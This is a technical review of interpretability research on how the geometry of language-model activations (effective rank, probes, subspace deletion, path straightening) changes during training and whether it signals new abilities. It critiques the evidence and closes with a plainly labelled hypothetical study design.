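Widely spaced checkpoints also limit what anyone can conclude about the order of events. Wang and colleagues treat two events as simultaneous if they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. When each checkpoint comes after twice as much training as the last, that means the amounts of training at the two events differ by less than a factor of 1.41.

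### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed effective rank through the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text and took the last token's activation in the last layer. The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry changed direction twice:

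| Phase | Effective rank | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls quickly | the learning rate is still rising to its peak |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | rises two- to threefold | predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences |
| Compression ("compression-seeking") | falls again | accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

The spectral decay exponent moved the opposite way, as expected. The order was the same in the middle layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters, though OLMo 7B seemed to go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

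To measure how closely a model follows word frequencies, Li and colleagues compared it with a lookup method that finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever followed it there. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, the correlation between the model's probabilities and those of the lookup method peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly.

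Accuracy on two question-answering tests improved on different schedules. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it rose during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, it stayed low for most of the expansion, then climbed steeply as the match with the lookup method levelled off. Accuracy therefore improved on one test while effective rank was rising and on both while it was falling, so the direction of change alone is a poor guide to whether a model is improving.

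Li and colleagues attribute the late jump on TriviaQA to the model learning to use longer stretches of context. The scoring could also contribute, since giving credit only for fully correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. The result places the improvement only within a long phase of training, which is too imprecise to establish a lead time for the geometry. They call their findings "primarily correlational". They couldn't repeat the training with other seeds, so their error bars show variation between samples of text, not between training runs.

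The link between compression and ability is no simpler after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers raised effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it throughout. With 16 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the model solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer. The fall in effective rank therefore accompanied both better performance with few attempts and a narrower range of problems the model could solve.

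### Two conditions that are enough to produce the phases

To find out why the phases occur, Li and colleagues built a model that multiplies an input by one matrix to get a short list of features, then multiplies the features by a second matrix to score each class. The classes stand for tokens, though the model has no attention layers and uses no text. Ordinary training on prediction error reproduced all three phases, but only if some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer feature dimensions than classes. When either condition was missing, the features' spread only grew and then levelled off.

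In the warm-up phase, the common classes separate, and the main directions of the two matrices line up. The model's predictions for the common classes then become more confident, which spreads its features over more directions. The rare classes separate last, when no unused dimensions are left for them, so the model reuses existing directions, especially those that are already strong.

Compression in this sense can occur even as the activations vary more in every direction. If a model's two eigenvalues, which measure the variance in each direction, are both 2, its effective rank is 2. If they grow to 9 and 3, the effective rank falls to 1.75.

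The toy model goes through the three phases without ever seeing a sentence, so the phases alone are not evidence that a model knows any trivia. The two may still be connected, because compression in the toy model starts when it learns rare classes, and the answers to trivia questions are often rare names. Nobody has tested whether this explains the timing in Pythia.

The two conditions also indicate which small models should go through the phases. TinyStories models meet both. Models trained on arithmetic often fail the second, because their vocabulary is only digits and a few letters. If an arithmetic model's effective rank collapses and recovers, this theory doesn't explain why.

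### The same prediction error with a different geometry

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, also found the expansion and compression in the centred activations of models with 254 million parameters. They trained four models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started from random weights. Each of the other three first trained on one of formal logic, artificial languages such as nested brackets, or simple procedures such as sorting. In each group of layers, effective rank rose early in training and fell later, but the turning point differed from layer to layer.

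They do not describe an initial collapse, possibly because they saved a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps, or about 390 million tokens. The collapse in the Pythia models is over within a few hundred steps.

Two of the four models, one trained first on logic and the other on artificial languages, finished with the same perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 11.074, but their geometry differed. The logic model had a lower effective rank during compression. It averaged 87.4 per cent on 17 simple tasks, such as manipulating strings and understanding short passages, compared with 80.3 per cent for the other model.

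Here two models with indistinguishable loss differed in geometry. But this is only one pair, with one full training run per model, and the logic exercises could have lowered the rank and improved the scores independently. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the three models with extra training, because Cheng, Aletras and Valentino kept only tasks on which at least one of those three reached 80 per cent.

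### A collapse before every hard task

Billa's study of small transformers is the most direct test of whether geometry changes before ability appears. Models of six sizes were trained on eight tasks: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and remainders (for example, 45 divided by 7 leaves 3). Each task had three levels of difficulty, and each model trained on all 24 combinations at once. Billa counted a task as acquired when accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed at or above that level for three checkpoints. Billa defined the geometric event as the lowest effective rank within the first 10,000 steps, measured on prompts from that task.

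Effective rank fell early in training and then recovered. On the three hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders) at the middle level of difficulty, it reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task. This was true for all six model sizes and all three training seeds, 54 cases in total. For easy tasks there was often no gap between the two, which Billa attributes to the models learning them while effective rank was still falling.

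The depth of the collapse depended on the task. On remainders, effective rank fell to about 2 in models of every size, while on multiplication its minimum was higher in larger models. Billa suggests that remainders need only two dimensions because the numbers fit on a circle. This is doubtful because the models had to handle several divisors at once (7, 11 and 13 at the middle level), and the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles for a single divisor. Effective rank also reached its minimum thousands of steps before the models could work out remainders, when there is no reason to expect the finished solution.

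As a second line of evidence, Billa trained linear probes to read the right answer from the activations at the last checkpoint before acquisition, and they scored much higher than the models. In the smallest model, the probe for addition got 75 per cent of the answer's characters right, while the model got 43 per cent of whole answers right. These scores may reflect the same level of skill, since a model that gets each of three digits right 75 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right 42 per cent of the time. The gap in sorting is harder to explain this way, because a probe that gets 98 per cent of characters right should get about 90 per cent of five-digit answers right, but the model got 34 per cent.

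At the checkpoints Billa probed, the models already answered 29 to 50 per cent of the hard-task questions correctly, so calling this learning "hidden" overstates the gap between probe and model performance on those tasks.

### A clock would have done as well

The 100 per cent precursor rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definitions nearly guarantee it. The collapse comes within about the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the hard tasks are the ones the models learn late. At the middle level, no model acquired any hard task before step 2,600, so anything that happens in the first 2,500 steps counts as a precursor in all 18 cases.

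One such event is the end of the learning-rate warm-up, which Billa set at step 1,000 in every run. The table compares the timing of the collapse with this step across all three difficulty levels of the hard tasks. It leaves out the largest model, whose rate Billa gives only for the middle level.

| Model size | Lowest effective rank came before acquisition | Step 1,000 came before acquisition |
|---|---|---|
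| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 89% | 89% |

The fixed date gives the same result as the geometric measure at every model size, including the two exceptions, without using any activations. Each exception is one case in nine, most likely one-digit multiplication, which those two models had learned by steps 900 and 500.

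Repeating the runs with different seeds does not help with this problem, because in every run the collapse comes early and the hard tasks are learned late. The eight tasks in a model are not independent tests either, because one network learned all of them. A fall in effective rank on eight sets of prompts may be a single event in that network, caused by the first large updates to its weights. In the smallest model, a very noisy measure passed the same test. The sharpest curvature of the loss (how abruptly the loss changes as the weights change) also changed before the model learned each hard task, though on remainders it swung between 200 and 1,600 in the first 2,000 steps.

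A precursor should also indicate which ability will come next. Billa found that early effective rank separated easy tasks from hard ones in 93 per cent of comparisons, but within either group it predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance. For example, it did not predict whether a model would learn addition or multiplication first. The lead time also varied between runs. The smallest model acquired three-digit addition at step 7,500 in the main experiment and at step 19,500 in the baseline run of another experiment.

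Billa may not have centred the activations, which also casts doubt on the collapse itself. Suppose a cloud has a singular value of 1 in each of 127 directions, which gives an effective rank of 127. If training then shifts the whole cloud away from zero, adding one singular value of 100 to the uncentred calculation, the effective rank drops to about 30 even though the cloud's shape has not changed. Li and colleagues assume centred activations in their formula and still find an early collapse in larger models, so centring probably doesn't account for all of it, but Billa's floors near 2 need checking.

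### Collapses that no ability followed

The precursor rate is the share of acquired abilities that had a collapse before them. Someone watching a model in training needs to know what share of collapses lead to an ability, which the precursor rate doesn't measure.

The smallest model never learned two-digit multiplication in 100,000 steps, and Billa excluded it from the precursor count. Yet all six models collapsed on multiplication prompts, so the warning very probably appeared in this one too, without the ability following. In another run, Billa froze the last layer for the first 1,000 steps, and the same architecture learned the task at step 84,000. The first model may therefore have been unlucky rather than too small, but the collapse did not distinguish the two outcomes.

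The Pythia models provide a clearer example of a false alarm. In three of them, Billa found that effective rank fell by 50 to 90 per cent within the first few hundred steps on all seven ordinary benchmarks tested. Billa had predicted that none of these benchmarks would show a lead time between the change in geometry and the ability, because they are easy for models of this size, and none did. Billa then screened seven more tasks for an ability that appears late and chose logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects from clues.

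| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest effective rank | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Step at which it occurred | 32 | 32 |
| Best reported accuracy | 28%, at step 100,000 | 50%, at step 143,000 |
| Accuracy after that | fell to 4% | training ended |

Billa reports that geometry changed about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared in the larger model. He seems to count from step 1,000, when effective rank had recovered, to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24 per cent. By the 50 per cent rule, the ability arrived only at the very end of training, if at all. More importantly, the smaller model went through nearly the same collapse at the same step and never acquired the task, so an observer at step 1,000 would have had no basis for predicting which model would succeed.

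These results show that an event common to all training runs can't be a geometric precursor, though precursors may still exist. A better experiment would delay an ability and check whether the geometric change is delayed too. For example, a researcher could train a model on everything except multiplication for 20,000 steps and then add the multiplication examples. If effective rank on multiplication prompts collapses only at step 1,000, the collapse is tied to the start of training. A second collapse after step 20,000, before accuracy rises, would be evidence of a link with multiplication. The smallest version of Billa's experiment takes about one GPU-hour without the probes, so almost anyone could run a test like this.

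### Dating a single concept

Effective rank cannot separate one ability from another, probably because it describes the whole cloud. Wang and colleagues looked at single concepts in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Their twelve concepts included parts of speech, names of people and places, and how common a word is. They trained a linear probe for each concept at 19 checkpoints, and the probe's weights define a subspace for that concept.

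They then asked how much the model's prediction error depends on that subspace. For an activation $h$, the gradient $g$ of the loss shows how a small change in each coordinate of $h$ would change the error. If $U$ holds $k$ perpendicular directions that span the concept's subspace in a model of width $d$, the share of the gradient inside it is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}$$

where both sums run over many tokens. A random subspace of the same size would get a share of $k/d$ on average, so the researchers compute $\log_2\left(\pi \div \frac{k}{d}\right)$. They subtract the same quantity for a control probe, which they train on randomly assigned labels, and call the difference Concept Energy.

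In a 64-wide model, for example, a random subspace of four directions would get 6.25 per cent of the gradient. If the concept's subspace gets 25 per cent, four times as much, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 2. If the control gets 12.5 per cent, its logarithm is 1, and the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

Concept Energy measures how much the loss depends on a concept, rather than the shape of the activation cloud. A concept can be easy to read from the activations long after the loss has stopped depending on it, and for several concepts Concept Energy rose and fell while the probe's score stayed high. Because the calculation uses the correct next token, Concept Energy also depends on how well the model predicts.

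Concept Energy usually peaked before the probe's score rose fastest. The result depended heavily on the choice of peak, however:

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

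The main result uses the earliest clear peak, on the reasoning that precedence is about when the loss first involves a concept. But about 45 per cent of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, and comparing the earliest of several peaks with the single fastest rise of another curve biases the result towards Concept Energy coming first. With the half-total rule, which does not have this bias, the evidence for precedence nearly disappears. Leaving the probes' inputs uncentred did not change the counts, which rules out one artefact that remains possible in Billa's study.

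Most of these comparisons are between two internal measurements. For subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour by checking whether Pythia-410M gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The probe's score rose fastest around step 297, Concept Energy peaked around step 357, and behaviour improved fastest around step 1,414. The two internal events were too close together to tell which came first, but both came about two checkpoints before the fastest improvement in behaviour.

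This is the best example here of an internal change that preceded a specific ability, though the gap between the two may be shorter than it looks. The probe predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and the last word before the verb was enough to get 84.7 per cent right. The probe reached 93 per cent, clearly more than that word alone could explain, only after about 1,000 training steps, close to when the model's behaviour changed. The earlier rise in the probe's accuracy may reflect a cruder use of nearby words. The probe's sentences also differed from those in the behavioural test, and Wang and colleagues used only one training run per model size.

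### A curve that forms together with the ability

Chaudhari tracked a character-counting curve in a small transformer, and the curve has an obvious role in the model's task. It formed abruptly, just as the model began to break lines accurately, so it did not precede the ability.

If a model needs the curve to place line breaks, the two should appear at about the same time, since the ability can't appear before the curve and probably follows soon after it. Modular addition is different because memorised answers can hide a growing general solution, so the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues could improve before accuracy on unseen pairs did. A structure that appears at the same time as an ability cannot forecast it, but it could still be a good indicator by showing that a model has the ability when its answers are unreliable.

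Researchers can also shift the transition by changing the scale of the starting weights, because smaller weights made it slower in Chaudhari's model. If the curve and the accurate line breaks still appear together at every starting scale, chance and the general progress of training are poor explanations for their timing.

In the strongest part of the study, deleting the subspace for character counts had no effect on the model early in training. As the curve took shape, the same deletion raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) instead fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its character counts along a helix, and proposes that shape as a target for improving line breaks.

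## Testing whether the structure is tied to the ability

Chaudhari's deletion experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation or a timeline because it changes the model and measures the effect on the ability. Researchers can also change the geometry without changing the outputs, check whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and look for abilities that occur without the expected structure. Each of these tests can give misleading results for different reasons.

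### Can the geometry change while the outputs stay the same?

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Switching from one set to another is called a function-preserving reparameterisation. If the switch changes a geometric measure, that measure depends partly on how the weights store the computation, not only on what the model can do.

Suppose a linear layer produces two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and another linear layer reads them. The effective rank is 2. Now multiply the weights that produce the first coordinate by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. Every output stays the same, but the variances are now 100 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.990 and 0.010. The effective rank, computed from the eigenvalues, becomes

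$$\exp\left(-0.990 \ln 0.990 - 0.010 \ln 0.010\right) \approx 1.06$$

The version based on singular values falls less, to 1.36. By either version, the model seems to have lost a dimension, but the two networks give the same output for every prompt.

The residual stream of a real transformer does not allow this particular change. Before the stream enters a layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates. It turns the second coordinate of (3, 4) into 1.13. Making the first coordinate ten times larger gives (30, 4), whose second coordinate becomes 0.19. The next layer cannot undo this shrinkage with fixed weights, because the amount differs from token to token.

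Rotations do not change a vector's length, so they cause no such problem. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, sets out which rotations preserve a model's function. A model with RMSNorm allows any rotation or reflection of the residual stream, provided the neighbouring weights absorb the normalisation's learned scaling factors and rotate to match. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Multiplying everything written to the stream by the same number is also harmless in practice if every layer normalises what it reads.

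There is more freedom inside a layer. In a feedforward network with ReLU, researchers can multiply one unit's input weights and offset by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. In an attention head, they can apply any invertible linear map to the vectors that carry information between tokens, as long as the output weights reverse it. The same measure can therefore be safe in the residual stream and arbitrary a few operations later:

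| Measure | Rotation | Every coordinate × 10 | One coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, participation ratio, spectral decay exponent | same | same | can change |
| TwoNN estimate | same | same | can change |
| Standard variability of clusters | same | same | can change |
| Wu and Papyan's version of variability | same | changes | can change |
| Effective rank after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | can change | same | same |
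| Accuracy of a linear probe with no penalty on its weights | same | same | same |

The linear fit that recovers belief states from activations survives all three changes for the same reason as the linear probe.

Karasan's example of a measure that fails is parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal directions are more than noise. One version shuffles each column of the activation matrix separately, which preserves the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations. It then keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues are larger than those of the shuffled data. In a large cloud with the covariance matrix from the first section's example, both variances are 5 and the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. After shuffling, both eigenvalues are close to 5, so the method keeps one direction. Rotating the original cloud by 45 degrees removes the covariance, so shuffling has almost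 no effect. The largest shuffled eigenvalue is then also about 9, and the method keeps no directions.

To see whether this matters in practice, Karasan rotated five models with roughly 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and confirmed that their outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. After rotation, parallel analysis gave a different number of directions for 79 per cent of texts in the median comparison. The change was usually small, about 2 directions out of 39. But when Karasan used the directions to judge whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, rotation reversed 26 per cent of the judgements in the median comparison. Repeating the shuffle with a new random seed reversed none of 1,200 judgements.

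Two alternative scores, built from inner products between activations, changed by at most one part in ten million and worked about as well for identifying the evidence. None of the geometric scores consistently beat the log-probability of the answer, which is computed without geometry.

Passing this test is not enough to tie a measure to capability, since the effective rank of an untrained model passes too. A measure that fails because it depends on scaling could still rank models that share the same training settings, because training with weight decay tends to avoid the stretched version. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for a pair of weights of 1 and 1 but 100.01 for 10 and 0.1. Rescaling can also change how fast weights learn, so two networks with identical outputs on every prompt may respond differently to light fine-tuning and therefore differ in capability.

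### Does removing the structure remove the ability?

If a model needs a subspace for a task, deleting that subspace should damage its performance on the task. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. The deletion replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^\top(h - \mu)$$

Researchers can delete the subspace by setting the activation's position in it to the average and leaving everything else alone, which tests whether the model needs those directions. They can also do the opposite and keep only the subspace, to test whether those directions are enough.

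Li and colleagues tried both on the principal directions of six models and measured accuracy on SciQ, whose questions have four options:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
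| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

The directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for answering the questions. Li and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They conclude that the ability is spread over the whole spectrum, and that this supports measures such as effective rank, which use every eigenvalue.

The results also give a reason to doubt effective rank as an indicator of the ability. Suppose 10 of 2,000 directions share 90 per cent of the variance equally and the other 1,990 share the rest equally. The effective rank, computed from the eigenvalues, is 23.5, and deleting the top ten directions raises it to 1,990. If accuracy barely changes after such a deletion, effective rank can change greatly with little change in the ability.

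The damage from keeping only ten directions is also hard to interpret. Pythia-1B has 2,048 dimensions, so this deletes more than 99 per cent of them. A model reduced to ten directions should do badly at nearly everything, given Godey and colleagues' findings on narrow output layers. In all six models, accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Loss of knowledge alone would bring it to about 25 per cent, so the damaged models probably chose wrong options because of something unrelated to knowledge, such as the options' length or wording.

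Even a small deletion can do unrelated damage. Features in superposition overlap, so deleting one removes part of others. If five features point to the corners of a pentagon, deleting the direction of one removes 10 per cent of the squared length of each neighbouring feature and 65 per cent of each of the other two. Normalisation can add to the damage. If a deletion reduces an activation's length from 10 to 2, RMSNorm makes what remains five times larger than before. Setting a coordinate to zero can also be worse than replacing it with its average. If the coordinate normally lies between 90 and 110, the later layers have never received a zero there.

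Deleting random subspaces of the same size shows how much damage any deletion would do. Researchers can draw 99 of them, and if the candidate subspace does more damage than every one, the result has a p-value of 0.01. But ten random directions out of 2,048 contain only about 0.5 per cent of the variance on average, while a candidate subspace may contain far more. Another control should therefore disturb the activations by the same total amount, for example with random noise. Researchers also need to measure an unrelated ability. A convincing result for addition might look like this:

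| Change to the activations | Addition | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Delete the candidate subspace (10 directions) | 30% | 84% |
| Delete 10 random directions | 89% | 85% |
| Add random noise as large as the candidate deletion | 82% | 79% |

If deleting the candidate subspace had also reduced the grammar score to 50 per cent, the subspace might be important to the whole model, and the result would reveal little about addition. Li and colleagues' table does not include random subspaces for comparison. Chaudhari's experiment has a partial control, because the same deletion was harmless early in training.

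Deleting a structure may leave a model's answer intact even if the model uses that structure, because the model may have a second way to compute the answer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that a strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, which makes that feature look like the only mechanism. They also point out that researchers usually choose what to delete with methods such as principal component analysis. Researchers won't think to delete a feature that those methods miss.

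### Does a probe find what the model uses?

A probe with high accuracy shows that information can be extracted from the activations, but much of that accuracy may come from the probe's own training. With 64-dimensional activations, a linear probe can separate almost any 65 points into two groups, whatever their labels, and can separate 130 points for half of all possible labellings. Testing on new examples exposes this overfitting only if those examples cannot be solved from memory.

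Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "ball" might always have label 3. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

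Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 92 per cent accuracy and the random groups with 60 per cent. A larger probe with its own hidden layer gets 94 and 90 per cent. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 32 for the linear probe, so its result is much weaker evidence about the model's activations.

Control labels have to suit the task. If every prompt is an addition problem that ends in an equals sign, labels based on the final word would all be the same. A researcher could instead assign a random digit to each first number and use it as the label, so that "12+34=" and "12+71=" share a label, then compare the accuracy of a probe trained on these labels with that of a probe for the first digit of the answer.

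Selectivity does not show whether training created the information, so researchers also need to test the same probe on untrained weights. Billa's probes for comparing two numbers did well in that test. A probe can tell whether 34 is less than 71 by weighting the tens digits by 10 and the units digits by 1, then checking the sign of the difference. Random layers scramble the digits but do not necessarily erase them, so this can work even on an untrained model. The useful measure is how much more accurate the probe is on the trained model than on the untrained one.

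A probe can pass both controls and still find information that the model never uses. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in the data, and the model's later layers read only one of them. A probe that reads the other would be perfectly accurate, yet changing that coordinate would have no effect on any answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore count a pattern of activity as a representation only if people can reliably decode the information from it and changing it changes behaviour in the expected way.

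For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the smallest change that reverses its reading exactly is

$$h' = h - \frac{2(w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which turns a score of $w \cdot h + b$ into its negative. If the probe reads "less than" and the model uses the same information, its answer should change from "less" to "greater". Random changes of the same length are again a necessary control, since a large enough push in any direction will alter some answers.

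This test can fail when the information lies on a curve. In a study of number lists, Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations in a straight line from one mean to another, which changed both the mean and the spread that the model predicted. When they followed the curve instead, the predicted mean changed and the spread stayed nearly constant. A researcher who tried only the straight line might have concluded that the model does not represent the mean separately from the spread.

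Low probe accuracy is weak evidence that information is missing. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows correct calculations on encrypted data. The result of each step is also encrypted and looks like noise to anyone without the key. They note that the technique is too slow for many practical purposes, which suggests why ordinary networks might use simpler formats. But the example shows that a system can compute with information that no linear probe could find.

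### Straighter paths that only sometimes accompany better predictions

Removing a structure or testing a probe examines one model closely. Researchers can also test a general claim about geometry by checking whether the structure still accompanies the ability across several kinds of task. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for trajectory straightening in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*.

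The activations of consecutive tokens form a path. If $v_k$ is the step from token $k$ to the next one, the path's curvature at that point is the angle between two steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

Straightening is the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in a later one. For example, three tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) make a turn of 90 degrees. If a later layer puts them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.2), the turn is 11 degrees, so the path has straightened by 79 degrees. The hypothesis is that a straight path makes the next token easier to predict, because the model can continue the line.

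Hosseini and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-27B. With ordinary text, the path straightened most in the middle layers, and much less when the words were in random order. They then arranged 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. As the walk got longer, the model gave higher scores to valid next words and the path became straighter. The correlation between the scores and the straightening was 0.99, but it used averages for only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly.

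Another grid provides better evidence. Each of its 16 positions had four interchangeable words, and the team left certain pairs of neighbouring words out of the context. The model still favoured those pairs in a later test, and its path over them was straighter than over pairs from early in the context. It could not have memorised the missing pairs from the context, so both results suggest that it had inferred the hidden grid.

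The link disappeared in question-and-answer prompts. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, the path through the formatting between question and answer became straighter as examples were added, but the path through the answers did not. With eight solved riddles in the prompt, the path through the list of options was straighter than with none, but the path through the answer was less straight. Averaging straightness over the whole prompt could therefore make the effect of a repeated template look like learning.

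The authors conclude that a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of context. This is plausible, but the country analysis concentrates on questions the model answered correctly, so it cannot show whether right answers follow straighter paths than wrong ones. They made no causal interventions and tested only the Gemma 2 family. The results rule out straightening as a general indicator of whether a model can learn a task from its prompt.

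### An easy feature can hide a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues describe experiments that show a more basic separation between geometry and ability. A small feedforward network learned to output two properties of its input, an easy one that a linear function could compute and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every unseen example. In its last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent, though the network used the same kind of linear readout for each.

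This difference could mislead anyone measuring dimension. Suppose the easy property's direction holds 50 per cent of the variance, and the hard property's direction and nine others hold 5 per cent each. The participation ratio is 3.6. Removing the hard property's direction would lower it only to 3.3, so losing an entire ability would barely change the measure, while removing the easy property's direction would raise it to 10.

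Part of the cause is the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features they learn first take up more variance. When the team trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. The rest comes largely from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear property. Consider whether exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. A network could compute this from either of two pairs of hidden units:

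| A | B | Units for "only A" and "only B" | Units for "at least one" and "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| true | false | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| false | true | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| true | true | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Adding the "only A" and "only B" units gives the right answer, and so does subtracting "both" from "at least one". But the first pair of units has the same activations in the first and last rows, and the second pair has the same activations in the two middle rows, so neither pair's activations can be computed from the other's. Networks trained on the same hard task can therefore have quite different activations. In one comparison, networks that had learned only hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

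Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, because the features do differ and a smaller disturbance can disrupt a feature with little variance. They are sympathetic to this view, but reply that the differences still bias the conclusions people draw from standard analyses. They do not reject the study of activations, since the easy feature that dominates the variance does affect the outputs.

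Changing the measure does not solve the problem. Similar biases appeared with cosine similarity, which depends less on variance. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise equal weight, and in the two-property network only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of that behaviour the known features cause. For a small language model, this means searching for each ability's subspace separately, including subspaces that account for little variance.

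### Identical outputs from different internal structures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and produces its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same architecture and learned to copy the skull by conventional training.

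The pictures are effectively identical, but the networks produce them differently. Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so its activity is also a picture. Left–right symmetry appears early in the Picbreeder network and persists through the layers, but appears only at the output of the conventionally trained network. Changing certain individual weights in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth or closes an eye, while similar changes in the other network distort the skull.

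Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised version a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because changing one part affects unrelated parts. They suggest that large language models may have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate counting mechanisms could explain this, but so could a single mechanism that some words disrupt.

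The trained network might look organised if its activations were rotated. The team replies to this objection that the network's hidden units contain fine patterns unlike anything in the skull image, and that the disorder remains when they view the activations along principal directions or change the weights in random directions. This is a reasonable answer for the skull, but it does not establish that language models have fractured representations, since each of these networks learned a single image.

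Karasan's transformations only re-express one computation in new coordinates, so a good measure should stay the same under them. It may still differ between the two skull networks, which produce the same output through different computations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a related point, that two representations can be equivalent when judged by observed outputs yet differ when someone intervenes on them.

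Kumar and colleagues argue that a network with an organised representation should learn related things more easily. Changing one weight at a time tests this only indirectly, because training changes many weights together. A direct test would fine-tune both networks to draw the same skull with its mouth open and count the training steps each one needs. The test should include a rescaled copy of the conventionally trained network, because rescaling alone can change how fast a network learns.

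## Designing a complete test, with a worked example

Each test described so far guards against one kind of error, so a convincing study would have to combine most of them. The study below is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It is designed to test whether the geometry of activations in small models trained on stories indicates how well the models can do three simple tasks.

### The models and the three abilities

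The researchers train models at three of the sizes that Finke and colleagues used: 1.25 million parameters (four layers, width 128), 5 million (six layers, width 256) and 11 million (six layers, width 384). At each size, they train one family of models on SimpleStories, one on TinyStories, and one on SimpleStories with a different transformer design. With 15 seeds for each combination of size and family, that makes 135 models. Finke and colleagues could train each of their models on one A100 GPU within 12 hours, so the whole set should take at most about 1,600 GPU-hours.

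All 135 models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Replacing the GPT-2 tokenizer with a smaller one made for simple stories raised the coherence score of one model's stories by 26.7 points out of 100, and an effect that large could easily hide a difference between seeds. Prediction loss per token is also comparable only between models that split text the same way.

Each ability has prompts with one right and one wrong continuation:

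| Ability | Example prompt | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an object | Mia gave the ball to Leo. Now the ball belongs to | Leo | Mia |
| Understanding a contrast | Mia wanted the red cup, not the blue cup. She took the | red | blue |
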